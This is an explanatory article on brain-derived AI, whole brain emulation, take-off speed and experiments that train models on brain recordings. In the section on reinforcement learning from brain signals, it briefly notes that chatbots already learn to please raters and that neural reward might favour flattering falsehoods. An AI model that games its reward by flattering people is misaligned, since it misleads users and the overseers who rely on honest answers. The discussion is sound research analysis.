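# Brain-derived AI, whole brain emulation and the speed of AI take-off

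## What are brain-derived AI, brain emulation and take-off?

Brain-derived AI is artificial intelligence (AI) built from measurements of brains. The measurements may be of a brain's activity, such as the electrical signals at the scalp of someone reading a sentence, or of its wiring, meaning which cells connect to which. The most ambitious form is whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain that works by the same internal processes as the original. Nobody has emulated a whole human brain. Emulation matters outside neuroscience because software is easy to copy and can run on faster machines, and some writers have argued that the first working emulation could set off rapid growth in machine intelligence, known as a take-off. Today's large language models are instead purpose-built AI, which developers design and train without copying a brain.

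### Neurons, synapses and recordings

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded spikes from a single sensory nerve fibre and found that stronger stimuli produced more frequent spikes. Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, junctions where a spike in one cell usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, so even this basic count is uncertain by a factor of ten. Other chemicals, including neuromodulators such as dopamine and short protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, act more slowly and widely to change how groups of neurons respond. Most recording methods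 miss these chemicals.

A neural recording is a measurement of brain activity over time. An ideal one would cover every neuron, include every spike and last for years. Every existing method falls short in at least one of these respects, as these figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show.

| Method | What it detects | Area covered | Detail in space | Detail in time | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
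| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp | Mostly the outer layers of the brain | 1 cm or more, millions of neurons together | 250 to over 1,000 samples a second | None |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Oxygen in the blood | Whole brain | About 1 mm at high resolution, tens of thousands of neurons together | About 10 seconds for one response | None |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood flow | Reportedly over 30% of a human brain | About 0.1 mm | 0.4 seconds, plus a lag of about 1 second in the blood | Usually a window in the skull |
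| Implanted electrodes | Spikes | Tissue right beside the electrodes | Single neurons | Milliseconds or better | Yes, into the brain |
| Calcium imaging | Light from an engineered protein that reacts when a neuron fires | Up to about a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain | Single neurons | Often 1 to 30 images a second, too slow for many single spikes | Skull window in mice, plus genetic engineering |
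| Voltage imaging | Light that changes with a neuron's voltage | Hundreds of neurons in mice, tens of thousands in young zebrafish | Single neurons | Hundreds of images a second in mice, fast enough for spikes | Skull window in mice, usually plus genetic engineering |

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents. Like EEG, it needs no surgery and samples quickly, but it locates activity only roughly. In fMRI, the blood responds so slowly that a single image can mix the effects of more than twenty spoken words. Surgeons have also placed dense silicon probes in patients during brain operations and recorded as many as 100 neurons at a time, about one in a billion, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. The optical methods record a far larger share of neurons in mice and fish, but they depend on altered genes and on light reaching the cells, and for now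 both ethics and biology rule them out in people.

Zanichelli and colleagues say it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Elsewhere in the same work, they limit this claim to current and near-future technology. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since they think ultrasound might one day record at single-cell scale across a brain the size of a mouse's.

Mapping a brain's wiring requires different tools and a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Fixed tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary, so mapping the wiring of a large brain is more realistic than recording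 all of its activity. However, an electron microscope reveals little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires.

### Three routes from brains to AI

The least disruptive route is to add brain recordings to the training of an ordinary AI model. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for doing this with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Chatbots learn mostly from what people visibly do, such as writing and speaking. Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, Donoso treats this behaviour as a projection of brain activity, and hopes that recordings, though they capture only part of that activity, hold traces of perception, valuation or planning that don't appear in what people write. Developers now tune chatbots with people's ratings of their answers. In "reinforcement learning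 from human brain", one of Donoso's two proposed methods, neural signals would help guide this kind of training. The result would be a brain-trained model, trained on recordings as a supplement to the usual text and images.

Scanners almost certainly pick up something that behaviour does not show. Whether it makes a model better is a separate question. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, addresses that question in a theoretical paper but reports no trial with a large model.

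Emulation is much more demanding. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes three stages: scan a brain in fine detail, translate the images into a software model with the right cells, connections and settings, and run the model on a computer with a simulated body. Suppose researchers train a snail to respond to some signal and then scan its brain. If the emulation also responds to the signal, the copying has preserved what the snail learned. The paper's central hypothesis is that the builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local update rules, by which the state of each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to know how the whole brain produces thought. Some update rules govern learning by setting how neurons and synapses change with experience. Without these, an emulation might behave like its original for a while, but it could not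 form new long-term memories.

The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". Let a system's state x change by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its input, and let its output be g(x(t)). Another system simulates it if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original only if its rule of change is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brains probably fail this test as written because they are likely to be chaotic, so two copies with a tiny initial difference would drift apart. They suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

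Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the memory itself, or report that there is none. The same distinction applies to brain activity predictors, also called digital twins or brain foundation models, which are easy to mistake for emulations. They describe one that was trained on 900 minutes of recordings of about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and predicts how individual neurons will respond to new films. However accurate its predictions, it is a simulation, because its inner layers are those of an artificial network and do not follow the mouse's wiring.

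The remaining route, brain-like AI, is to learn how brains work and use the principles without copying a particular brain. A familiar example is the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images that Donoso lists among those inspired by research on nervous systems. Each of its artificial neurons responds to a small patch of the picture, and later layers combine the results, loosely as cells in the visual cortex do. Engineers would hope to gain a better way of learning that they could apply to any data, but they would not get anyone's memories or skills.

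### Take-off, and how intelligence can expand

A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast take-off lasts days to months and a slow one years to decades. The speed matters because governments, companies and researchers can correct far fewer mistakes in a month than in twenty years.

Take-off refers to how quickly capability rises, and an intelligence explosion is one possible cause. The British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. More generally, an intelligence explosion is growth that feeds on itself because smarter or more numerous systems improve the next ones. A fast rise could also come from a single jump without feedback, for instance if the first emulation ran on computers that were already plentiful. Writers on the subject call this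 a hardware overhang, meaning that the computing power exists before the software that can use it, so many copies can run at once.

Machine intelligence can increase in speed, number or quality, a division that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

- **Faster minds** do what a human mind does in less time. The real-time factor measures this. An emulation with a factor of 5 lives through five subjective hours in each hour on the clock, and one with a factor of 0.01 needs more than four days to get through a single hour.
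- **More minds** come from copying. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, while a trained emulation takes as long to duplicate as its files take to transfer, provided there is a computer free to run it.
- **Better minds** can solve problems that the original could not solve with any amount of time or any number of colleagues like itself.

Because emulations are software, good enough hardware could run them faster or run many copies. Speed and numbers compete for hardware to some extent, since machines that can run ten copies at normal speed might instead run one copy faster. Copying a brain does not produce a better mind, so a perfect emulation of an engineer would be no more skilled than the original. Improving on the original requires some of the understanding of the brain that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone arguing for an explosion therefore has to show either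 that speed and numbers are enough to keep the growth going, or that emulations would find ways to improve themselves.

### How the idea developed

In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on the feasibility of "uploading" a mind, an idea long used in science fiction. The roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom came out of that workshop. It deals mainly with microscopes, image processing and computers and largely sets aside philosophical and social questions, though Sandberg and Bostrom note that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense". Emulation appealed to them partly because its goal seemed well defined, whereas AI research had no clear way to measure how far it was from success.

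Later in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop, debated the speed of take-off with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected emulations to transform a whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly.

Bostrom's 2014 book treated emulation as one of several paths to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace (2014) remarked that technology nearly always advances in small steps but that emulation might be an exception, since it amounts to stealing a finished design. She compared it to picking the lock on nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps nearby, where years of slow progress yield nothing until the lock opens. She also pointed out that this jump would come before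 any feedback, because emulations cannot help with the research until they exist.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in part. He thought emulation would be especially likely to bring a big jump, but he also saw a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it. While working towards a full copy, neuroscientists would learn principles that could make emulations cheaper or improve other kinds of AI. The reasoning for expecting an abrupt jump from emulation therefore also suggests that emulation is somewhat unlikely to arrive on its own. KatjaGrace replied that she would still expect a jump over much of that continuum, wherever a large part of the gain came from copying. Their disagreement depends on how much neuroscientists would have to understand before a copy worked, and in 2014 neither could cite an example of a copied brain.

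More recent work addresses both ends of the continuum. Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the 2008 roadmap with seventeen years of new data, while Donoso proposes feeding brain recordings to existing models instead of copying a brain. Donoso also discusses the possible consequences for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which makes brain data relevant to the take-off argument again through a method much less demanding than emulation.

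### What a fast take-off would need

Brain-derived AI would bring about a fast take-off only if five conditions all held. Researchers must be able to obtain the data. The abilities that matter must carry over from the brain to the model. The model must be cheap and fast enough to run in large numbers. Either the first jump in capability must be large enough by itself, or the growth must feed on itself. Finally, all this must happen before another technology produces the same result. Considering these conditions one at a time makes a fast take-off seem more likely than it is. For illustration, if each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be about 17 percent. A good case for any one condition therefore does little to show that brain-derived AI would bring about a fast take-off.

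Each route has a different weak point. A brain-trained model needs only modest recordings and should cost about as much to run as any similar model, so its success depends almost entirely on whether the recordings add an ability that text and images do not already supply. An emulation would inherit human abilities if it works, but it would need a huge amount of data and be very expensive to run. Brain-like AI might need only a discovery rather than a large dataset, but nobody can predict when that discovery would happen.

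In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list further assumptions that must hold for an emulation to have the brain's abilities. The most important is scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail below which the builders can replace the brain's workings with a simplified model and lose nothing that matters. Computers have such a level, since one can emulate an old machine bit by bit and ignore the currents in its wires, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep altering the large ones. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed the brain's cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, though this was a guess by people interested in the project. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They also assume that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects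 behaviour, and that it is enough to emulate the brain and some parts of the body.

The roadmap lists AI as a technology that might overtake emulation, and this last link has become the most doubtful since 2008. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, and a large survey of AI researchers gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues warn that all these methods are immature, and the dates could be wrong by decades. If they are roughly right, an emulation that first ran in 2060 would enter an economy that already had machines of human ability or better, and it could hardly have started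 the take-off.

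## How are brain recordings used to train an AI, and what has been gained?

Researchers have trained AI models on brain recordings since at least 2010, usually small models on narrow tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. In January 2026, Donoso proposed extending the method to the largest general-purpose models, and to recordings of how people value things and reason.

### The argument for recording thought

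Donoso treats behaviour as a projection of brain activity. He uses B(t) for all the activity in a person's brain over time and A(t) for its projection, the person's observable actions, such as typing a sentence. B*(t) is whatever a scanner or electrode records, and it approximates B(t). With unlimited recordings, someone could in principle reconstruct every sentence a person had written or spoken, and decoders can already recover some of the words that people imagine saying. Donoso sees no practical sense in reconstructing written or spoken sentences, since the sentences themselves cost far less to collect. He wants the part of B*(t) that does not appear in A(t).

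When someone chooses the next word of a sentence, activity in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards, might reveal how much the person expects to gain from the word. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, might show how seriously the person is considering other words. The finished text records only the chosen word, so a language model trained on text alone has to infer the rest, if it can.

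Donoso believes that missing information of this kind could partly explain why large models misread slightly altered images, misjudge what people want, struggle with long plans and make up facts. He matches each weakness to brain regions whose signals might help. He rates the amount of research on training models with brain signals as medium for perception, low for values and concepts, and very low for planning and reasoning, although one of his two methods targets planning and reasoning. Some of his evidence for these weaknesses comes from papers published in 2024 and 2025, so there may now be less for brain recordings to fix.

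Scanners also pick up head movements, breathing and daydreams, which don't appear in the text either and are unlikely to help a model. A useful signal has to be relevant to the task, stand out from the noise and contain information that the model could not have worked out from text. Donoso acknowledges that recordings are noisy and differ between people, and that it is difficult to infer a thought from activity in a region, but he replies that neuroscientists have still found many effects that others have replicated. He adds that training could use averages over a group, whereas a device for one user needs a precise reading of that user. This is a fair answer about noise, but it doesn't show that a large model would learn anything new from the signals. The argument is still a hypothesis because no experiment has tested it yet.

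### Reinforcement learning from human brain

Developers call the tuning of chatbots on people's ratings reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. Donoso's first method adds a measurement of the rater's brain:

1. A rater reads an answer while wearing an EEG cap or lying in an fMRI scanner, and rates it as usual.
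2. Software reduces the activity of brain regions involved in valuation to a single number for that answer.
3. The chatbot will go on to write many answers that nobody has read in a scanner, so the developers train a predictor to estimate the number for new answers.
4. The developers adjust the chatbot to raise the predicted rating and the neural number together.

In the last step, they look for the settings that make this quantity as large as possible:

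J(θ) = average of [ r_φ(x, y) + α · B_valuation(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

- θ stands for the chatbot's adjustable settings and J(θ) for the overall score. The average runs over prompts x from a dataset and the answers y that the chatbot gives to them.
- r_φ(x, y) is the predicted human rating, and φ stands for the settings of the model that predicts it.
- B_valuation(x, y) is the neural number, and α sets how much it counts. If α is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.
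- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a fixed earlier version. The logarithm grows when the chatbot favours answers that the earlier version rarely gave, and β sets the penalty for drifting away in this manner.

Suppose two answers both have a predicted rating of 0.6, but the neural number is 0.3 for one and −0.1 for the other. With α at 0.5, and ignoring the penalty for drift, the answers score 0.75 and 0.55. The chatbot would learn to prefer the first, even though their predicted ratings are the same.

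Donoso also suggests giving more weight to ratings when brain recordings indicate that the rater is confident, and tracking the rater's eyes to find out which passage caused a reaction. These signals have advantages over ratings because they vary continuously and some arise automatically, before the rater has decided what to say.

However, a valuation signal reflects what a person finds rewarding, which can include flattering falsehoods. Developers already have trouble with chatbots that learn to please their raters, and a neural signal of pleasure might make this worse. The predictor in step 3 is another weak point. Its only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so in practice it would be a second rating model, trained on brain signals instead of stated opinions. If the predictor is imperfect, a chatbot trained against it can learn to give answers that it scores highly but that would not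 produce a high valuation signal in any real brain.

Here too, better recordings cost more. Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little extra, but EEG largely misses activity in structures as deep as the ventral striatum. fMRI can measure that activity, but it costs much more and raters have to lie still. He hopes that software will eventually predict fMRI signals from EEG. As possible early evidence for the method, he cites a 2026 experiment that used EEG to match a language model's outputs to people's preferences in image generation, a much narrower task than improving a chatbot's answers in general.

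### Chain of thought from human brain

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. Developers can reward individual steps as well as final answers. In Donoso's second method, a person reads a reasoning step, or works through it, while a scanner records the regions that control attention and switch between strategies. Software turns the recording into a number that is high when the brain shows signs that the step is unreliable. Training then lowers the score of such steps:

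J(θ) = average of [ r_ψ(x, h, z) − β · log( π_θ(z|x, h) / π_ref(z|x, h) ) − γ · B_execution(x, h, z) ]

x is the problem, h is the reasoning so far and z is a possible next step. The term r_ψ(x, h, z) is the predicted human judgement of that step, and ψ is the settings of the model that predicts it. The middle term again penalises drift from an earlier version of the model being trained, this time in the probability of writing step z after x and h. B_execution(x, h, z) is the neural sign of unreliability, and γ sets its weight. Because this term is subtracted, the model being trained learns to avoid steps that would make a reader's brain register doubt. As in the first method, a predictor could estimate B_execution for steps that nobody has read in a scanner.

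Donoso sketches further uses. If nearly every possible next step gets a heavy penalty, whatever people say about the steps, the model could treat the whole line of reasoning as mistaken and return to an earlier point. A model might also continue when reliability is high, try another branch when it is low, and set up a smaller problem to settle the matter when it is in between.

People may work on a hard problem for days, but nobody can stay in a scanner that long. Donoso proposes splitting long problems into short ones and concedes that lessons from short tasks may not carry over. A volunteer who can't follow a correct proof may also show the same signs of doubt as one who has spotted an error, so the penalty could steer a model away from good reasoning that its volunteers found difficult. The method seems most useful on problems that the volunteers can solve, but developers can often check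 the answers to those without a scanner. Donoso leaves open whether human reasoning is close to the best possible or whether much more efficient ways of reasoning exist.

### What Donoso claims about general and superhuman AI

Donoso distinguishes two kinds of artificial general intelligence. The structural kind would reproduce the organisation of the human brain, or an equivalent, and acquire its own knowledge. The functional kind would only have to match knowledgeable people across a wide range of tasks. He writes that training on brain data would bring current models "arguably closer" to the functional kind, but that there is "no guarantee" it would remove all the obstacles.

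His main reason for optimism is that every human ability that models lack must exist somewhere in the human brain. This is true of B(t), the brain's full activity, but not necessarily of B*(t), the recording, which may miss the relevant cells or blur their activity together with that of millions of others.

He is more tentative about superintelligence. He writes that brain data "might even" open a path to it, because poor results with existing models could push researchers towards designs that make better use of neural signals, but he calls all such reflection speculative at this stage. He also describes the path as gradual, with a working system at every step, and compares it to the evolution of the brain. So even the most ambitious recent proposal for training AI on brain data does not predict the sudden jump that some writers expect from emulation.

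### How experimenters put recordings into training

Most researchers who train models on recordings add a second goal to the training. A model learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its errors, and the experimenters extend the loss like this:

L = L_task + λ · L_brain

L_task measures mistakes on the ordinary task, such as naming the object in a photograph. L_brain measures how badly the model predicts the recorded brain response to the same photograph, often as the squared difference between prediction and recording. The factor λ sets the balance between them. The experimenters attach a small extra layer that converts the model's internal activity into a predicted brain response. When the prediction is wrong, training changes both the extra layer and the model underneath, which is how information from the recording gets into the model. Some teams leave out L_task and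 fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training, on brain responses alone. They then test whether it has become better at other tasks.

Another approach keeps the training goal the same but changes how much each example counts. A photograph that produced a clear response in a volunteer's brain might count for more than one that produced a muddled one. In 2018, Ruth Fong, Walter Scheirer and David Cox used fMRI recordings to guide an object-recognition program. Donoso treats this work as foundational. The program was a classical machine-learning model, much simpler than today's networks.

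Recordings can also serve as a reward. When people watch a machine make a mistake, the voltage at their scalp changes in a characteristic way that software can detect in the EEG. Donoso cites robotics experiments from 2010 onwards in which a robot learns to avoid whatever triggers this error signal in a person watching it. The person doesn't have to press a button, but a button press would give the robot the same information. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that brain signals are convenient than that they contain something behaviour leaves out.

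### What the language experiments found

Schwartz (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading. BERT became better at predicting brain activity, including in people whose recordings it had not trained on. It became no worse at ordinary language tasks, though Schwartz did not claim it improved.

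Five years later, *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) claimed better performance. The researchers used three families of speech models, each with about 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They trained the models separately for each listener to predict activity at 30,000 to 50,000 points in the brain, using 24 of the 27 stories. For two of the families, the match to activity in language regions on new recordings rose by about 30 percent. The third, taken from OpenAI's Whisper, did not improve significantly on this measure.

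All three families did better at most of the ordinary tasks, such as identifying words and working out what action a spoken request called for. Recognising emotion was the exception. Moussa and colleagues show these gains only in plots, so their size is hard to state precisely. The best part of the study is its controls, which show that the improvement depended on the content of the recordings. When the team shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the stories, the benefit disappeared. Further training on the audio alone made almost no difference in the one family where they tried it.

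Another control is less encouraging for brain data. The team replaced the brain recordings with the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a speech model to predict that instead. On the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most, the model trained on Llama's activity did slightly better than the one trained on brain recordings. An existing text model could therefore provide the same benefit on those tasks without a scanner. Both tasks were modest. One was to list the speech sounds in a clip, and the other was to identify which of three sets of scripted sentences the clip came from. Moussa and colleagues describe the Whisper gains as substantial, but the untuned model had often performed close to chance, which left plenty of room for improvement.

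They also compared models of different sizes. A brain-tuned model with 90 million parameters performed nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same family with 320 million. That is impressive for 6.4 hours of recordings, but a developer could get the same result by using the larger model. With the amount of brain data held fixed, the benefit shrank as the models grew. It also shrank when the team used less brain data, so more recordings might restore some of the benefit for larger models.

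*Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models* (Negi, Oota and Deniz, 2025) gives exact scores for written language. Six people fluent in Chinese and English read eleven stories in each language in an fMRI scanner. The team fine-tuned an English and a Chinese version of BERT on seven of the stories. They trained each model to predict a brain response to a passage that was more like the real response to that passage than the responses to other passages. They then ran ten English tests from the GLUE collection and seven Chinese tests from CLUE, and compared the scores with the original models' scores. This table gives the average change, calculated from their scores, which are all on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

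| Model and recordings | English tests | Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT, trained on recordings of people reading English | +0.56 points | −0.34 points |
| Chinese BERT, trained on recordings of people reading Chinese | 0.0 points | +0.13 points |

The English model improved on nine of the ten English tests. Its largest gain was 2.4 points, on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and it lost 0.7 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Negi and colleagues report that the Chinese model improved on six of the seven Chinese tests, but two of the six were ties. They also report that the benefit carries over between languages, but the averages don't support this. Most of the changes are smaller than a point, and repeating the training from a different random start can easily change scores on tests like these by that much.

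*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, adds models that already handle several languages, and the results there look more consistent. In their conference slides, Negi and colleagues count improvements on eight of nine English tests and all seven Chinese tests when the recordings and the test share a language. Recordings from bilingual readers also worked better than recordings from monolingual readers in six of seven comparisons. These counts make a fluke less likely but don't show how large the improvements are, which matters more for the present question.

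Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, used a larger model without any additional training. A language model's attention mechanism sets how much each word influences the processing of the others. The team took EEG recordings of people reading, converted the strength of certain brain rhythms at each word into attention weights, and inserted the weights into the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. Reading comprehension improved by between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points, and recordings that were shuffled or out of step with the words did not produce the gain. Short and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Because the weights have to line up with the words, someone must read a text while wearing electrodes before the model can benefit on that text. This would be impractical for a chatbot that processes millions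 of pages, unless the brain signals could be predicted instead of recorded.

Some attempts have produced no clear improvement. A small team of AI safety researchers fine-tuned four text models on fMRI recordings of people judging moral scenarios, and on ETHICS, a set of questions about moral common sense. They hoped these models would answer the questions better than models trained on ETHICS alone. After about 450 training runs, they had found no consistent improvement, and the most promising result, a gain of 2.5 percent for one model, was within the margin of error. The models hadn't become better at predicting the brain responses either, so they may not have learned anything from the recordings. The failure is weak evidence against the general idea of training AI on brain recordings, but it bears directly on Donoso's hope of improving a model's values with brain data, since it is one of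 the few attempts to do something similar.

### A closer match to the brain is not greater ability

Many of these experiments report brain alignment, a measure of how well a model's internal activity predicts a brain's responses. To calculate it, researchers give the model and a volunteer the same material. They fit a simple formula that predicts the response at each point in the brain from the model's activity, then test it on material they held back. Moussa and colleagues define alignment for a brain region as the average of ρ/NC over all its points. ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. NC, the noise ceiling, estimates how much of the response could be predicted at all, given that a brain reacts a little differently each time it hears the same story.

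This calculation doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct, although alignment and ability often rise together. In *scaling brain models*, a study of more than 600 vision models at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that models which recognise objects more accurately also tend to predict brain responses better. But this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Children with bigger feet also read better, because both come with age. To find out whether better alignment causes better performance, researchers have to raise alignment on purpose and see whether performance changes.

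Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned vision models on both object recognition and brain prediction, using eight datasets covering fMRI, EEG, MEG and implanted electrodes. In a small model called ViT-S, alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, an increase of about 1 percent, while accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent, which means the model made about 6 percent more mistakes. Alignment also rose and accuracy fell in four other models, two of them larger versions of the same design.

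The small losses in accuracy are understandable, because a network has limited capacity and some of what it must learn to predict a visual cortex doesn't help it name objects. A different balance between the two goals might reduce the losses. Proponents can also point out that accuracy on standard photographs is only one kind of ability. Dapello and colleagues, for example, trained vision models to match recordings from macaque monkeys and found that the models became harder to fool with deliberately altered images. This sort of robustness is one of the benefits Donoso hopes for, and the EPFL accuracy figures wouldn't necessarily reflect it.

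Other findings from EPFL are harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment measures something like intelligence. As models were trained with more data and computing power, their alignment rose and then levelled off, and the most accurate models had similar alignment. So beyond a certain point, models can get better at recognising objects without becoming noticeably more brain-like. The largest and most reliable gains in alignment came from fitting the conversion formula to more pairs of pictures and brain responses. This doesn't change the vision model, so a higher score may just reflect a better formula for translating between the model and the brain.

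Many of these teams wanted a good predictor of brain activity, which is valuable to neuroscientists. Moussa and colleagues, for instance, hope their speech models will help explain how the brain processes language. But results about alignment with the brain matter to the take-off argument only when the models' abilities are also tested separately.

### Has anything improved a frontier model?

None of these experiments shows a gain in general capability at the scale of today's most capable AI models. The speech models had about 90 million parameters and the model that Short and colleagues steered had 3 billion, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The tests were also narrow. No team tested whether recordings help a model write complex software, do research or carry out a long plan, which are the abilities that would matter for an intelligence explosion. One of the tests, GLUE, dates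 from 2018, and stronger models reached its ceiling years ago.

The results from small models give little reason to expect that brain recordings would improve larger models much. The measured gains in language are mostly around a percentage point or less. In the speech experiments, the benefit shrank as the models grew, and for some tasks using a larger text model as the teacher worked as well as using brain recordings. The effect is real, since shuffled recordings did not reproduce it in two separate studies. But the recordings seem to add only a little that the small models had missed, and larger models may already have learned the same thing from text.

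The case for continuing is that researchers have left much untried. Almost all the experiments used signals from people who were looking, listening or reading. Donoso knows of only one recent study that trained a model on signals from regions involved in executive control. It used electrodes implanted in the cingulate cortex and concerned a decision-making task. Disappointing results with perception therefore don't rule out better ones with reasoning. In fine-tuning experiments at EPFL, alignment was still improving with more brain data when the data ran out, although nobody has shown that ability would improve too. McCay and colleagues have suggested that advances in neurotechnology could make powerful AI easier to build, but McCay (2026) considers it an open question whether neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI.

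Donoso doesn't assume that today's datasets are large enough. He would begin with existing models that predict brain activity, which can generate artificial recordings at little cost, then add EEG to rating sessions that companies already run, and expand only if the early trials succeed. A convincing trial would tune copies of one strong model on ratings alone, ratings with brain signals, ratings with shuffled brain signals, and ratings with the internal activity of another AI. The last copy matters because brain data narrowly lost to another AI's activity in the speech experiments. If the copy trained with real brain signals did better than the others on difficult problems that none of the volunteers had seen, Donoso's hypothesis would have its first serious support.

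## How much is brain data worth compared with other training data?

Developers who paid for brain recordings would have less money for other training data. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many ordinary training examples a recording can replace, and when the recording is worth its price.

### An exchange rate between recordings and labels

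A label is the correct answer that goes with an input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Lewis and colleagues use a very simple model of how labels and recordings arise:

label = β · x + label noise

recording = H(Ax + neural noise) + measurement noise

The input x is a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and β is the list of weights that a program has to learn. The matrix A reduces the D numbers to the brain's features, which are the d combinations that the brain responds to. The matrix H mixes those features into the scanner's channels. The model is linear Gaussian, meaning that all the relationships are linear and the inputs and noise follow bell curves.

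Suppose each input consists of 1,000 numbers, the brain responds to 100 combinations of them, and the correct answer depends almost entirely on the same 100 combinations. A program that used this information could concentrate on 100 weights instead of 1,000. The program that Lewis and colleagues analyse first finds the combinations by learning to predict the brain recordings from the inputs. It then learns the task from labels, with a penalty on weights that fall outside those combinations. The penalty has to weaken as labels accumulate. If it stays fixed, the program eventually does worse than one trained on labels alone, because the combinations the brain responds to never match the task perfectly.

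With n labels and no recordings, the program's avoidable error is about σ²D/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Recordings lower the error further:

error ≈ σ²D/n − c/n²

The quantity c depends on the recordings and on how well they suit the task. Adding V extra labels instead would lower the error by about Vσ²D/n². The two reductions are equal when V = c/(σ²D), so V is the number of labels that the recordings replace. A brain sample is one stimulus together with the brain's response to it. When labels are already plentiful, N brain samples replace about this many:

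V ≈ σ²(D − d)² / ( D × [ m² + δ(D − d)/N ] )

The exchange rate is V/N, the average number of labels that each brain sample replaces. Four things move it:

- Noisier labels (a larger σ²) make recordings worth more, because the task is harder to learn from labels alone.
- Fewer brain features (a smaller d) also make them worth more, because the program can discount more of the input. If the brain responded to all D numbers separately, recordings would be worth nothing.
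- Misalignment, m, is the size of the part of β that lies outside the brain's features. It sets a ceiling, since V can never exceed σ²(D − d)²/(Dm²) however many recordings there are. Halving m quadruples the ceiling.
- δ reflects how much noise there is in estimating the relevant features from recordings. A larger δ means that V approaches the ceiling more slowly, but the ceiling stays where it is. Extra channels can average out measurement noise, though not the variability of the neurons themselves.

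The following example uses invented numbers: D = 1,000, d = 100, σ² = 10, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. It assumes one brain sample every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, as Lewis and colleagues do for fMRI.

| Hours of recording | Labels replaced | Labels per brain sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,000 | 17 |
| 10 | 231,000 | 13 |
| 25 | 405,000 | 9 |
| 250 | 736,000 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 802,000 | 0.2 |

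The ceiling here is 810,000 labels, and the first 25 hours supply half of it. The next 2,475 hours supply nearly all the rest.

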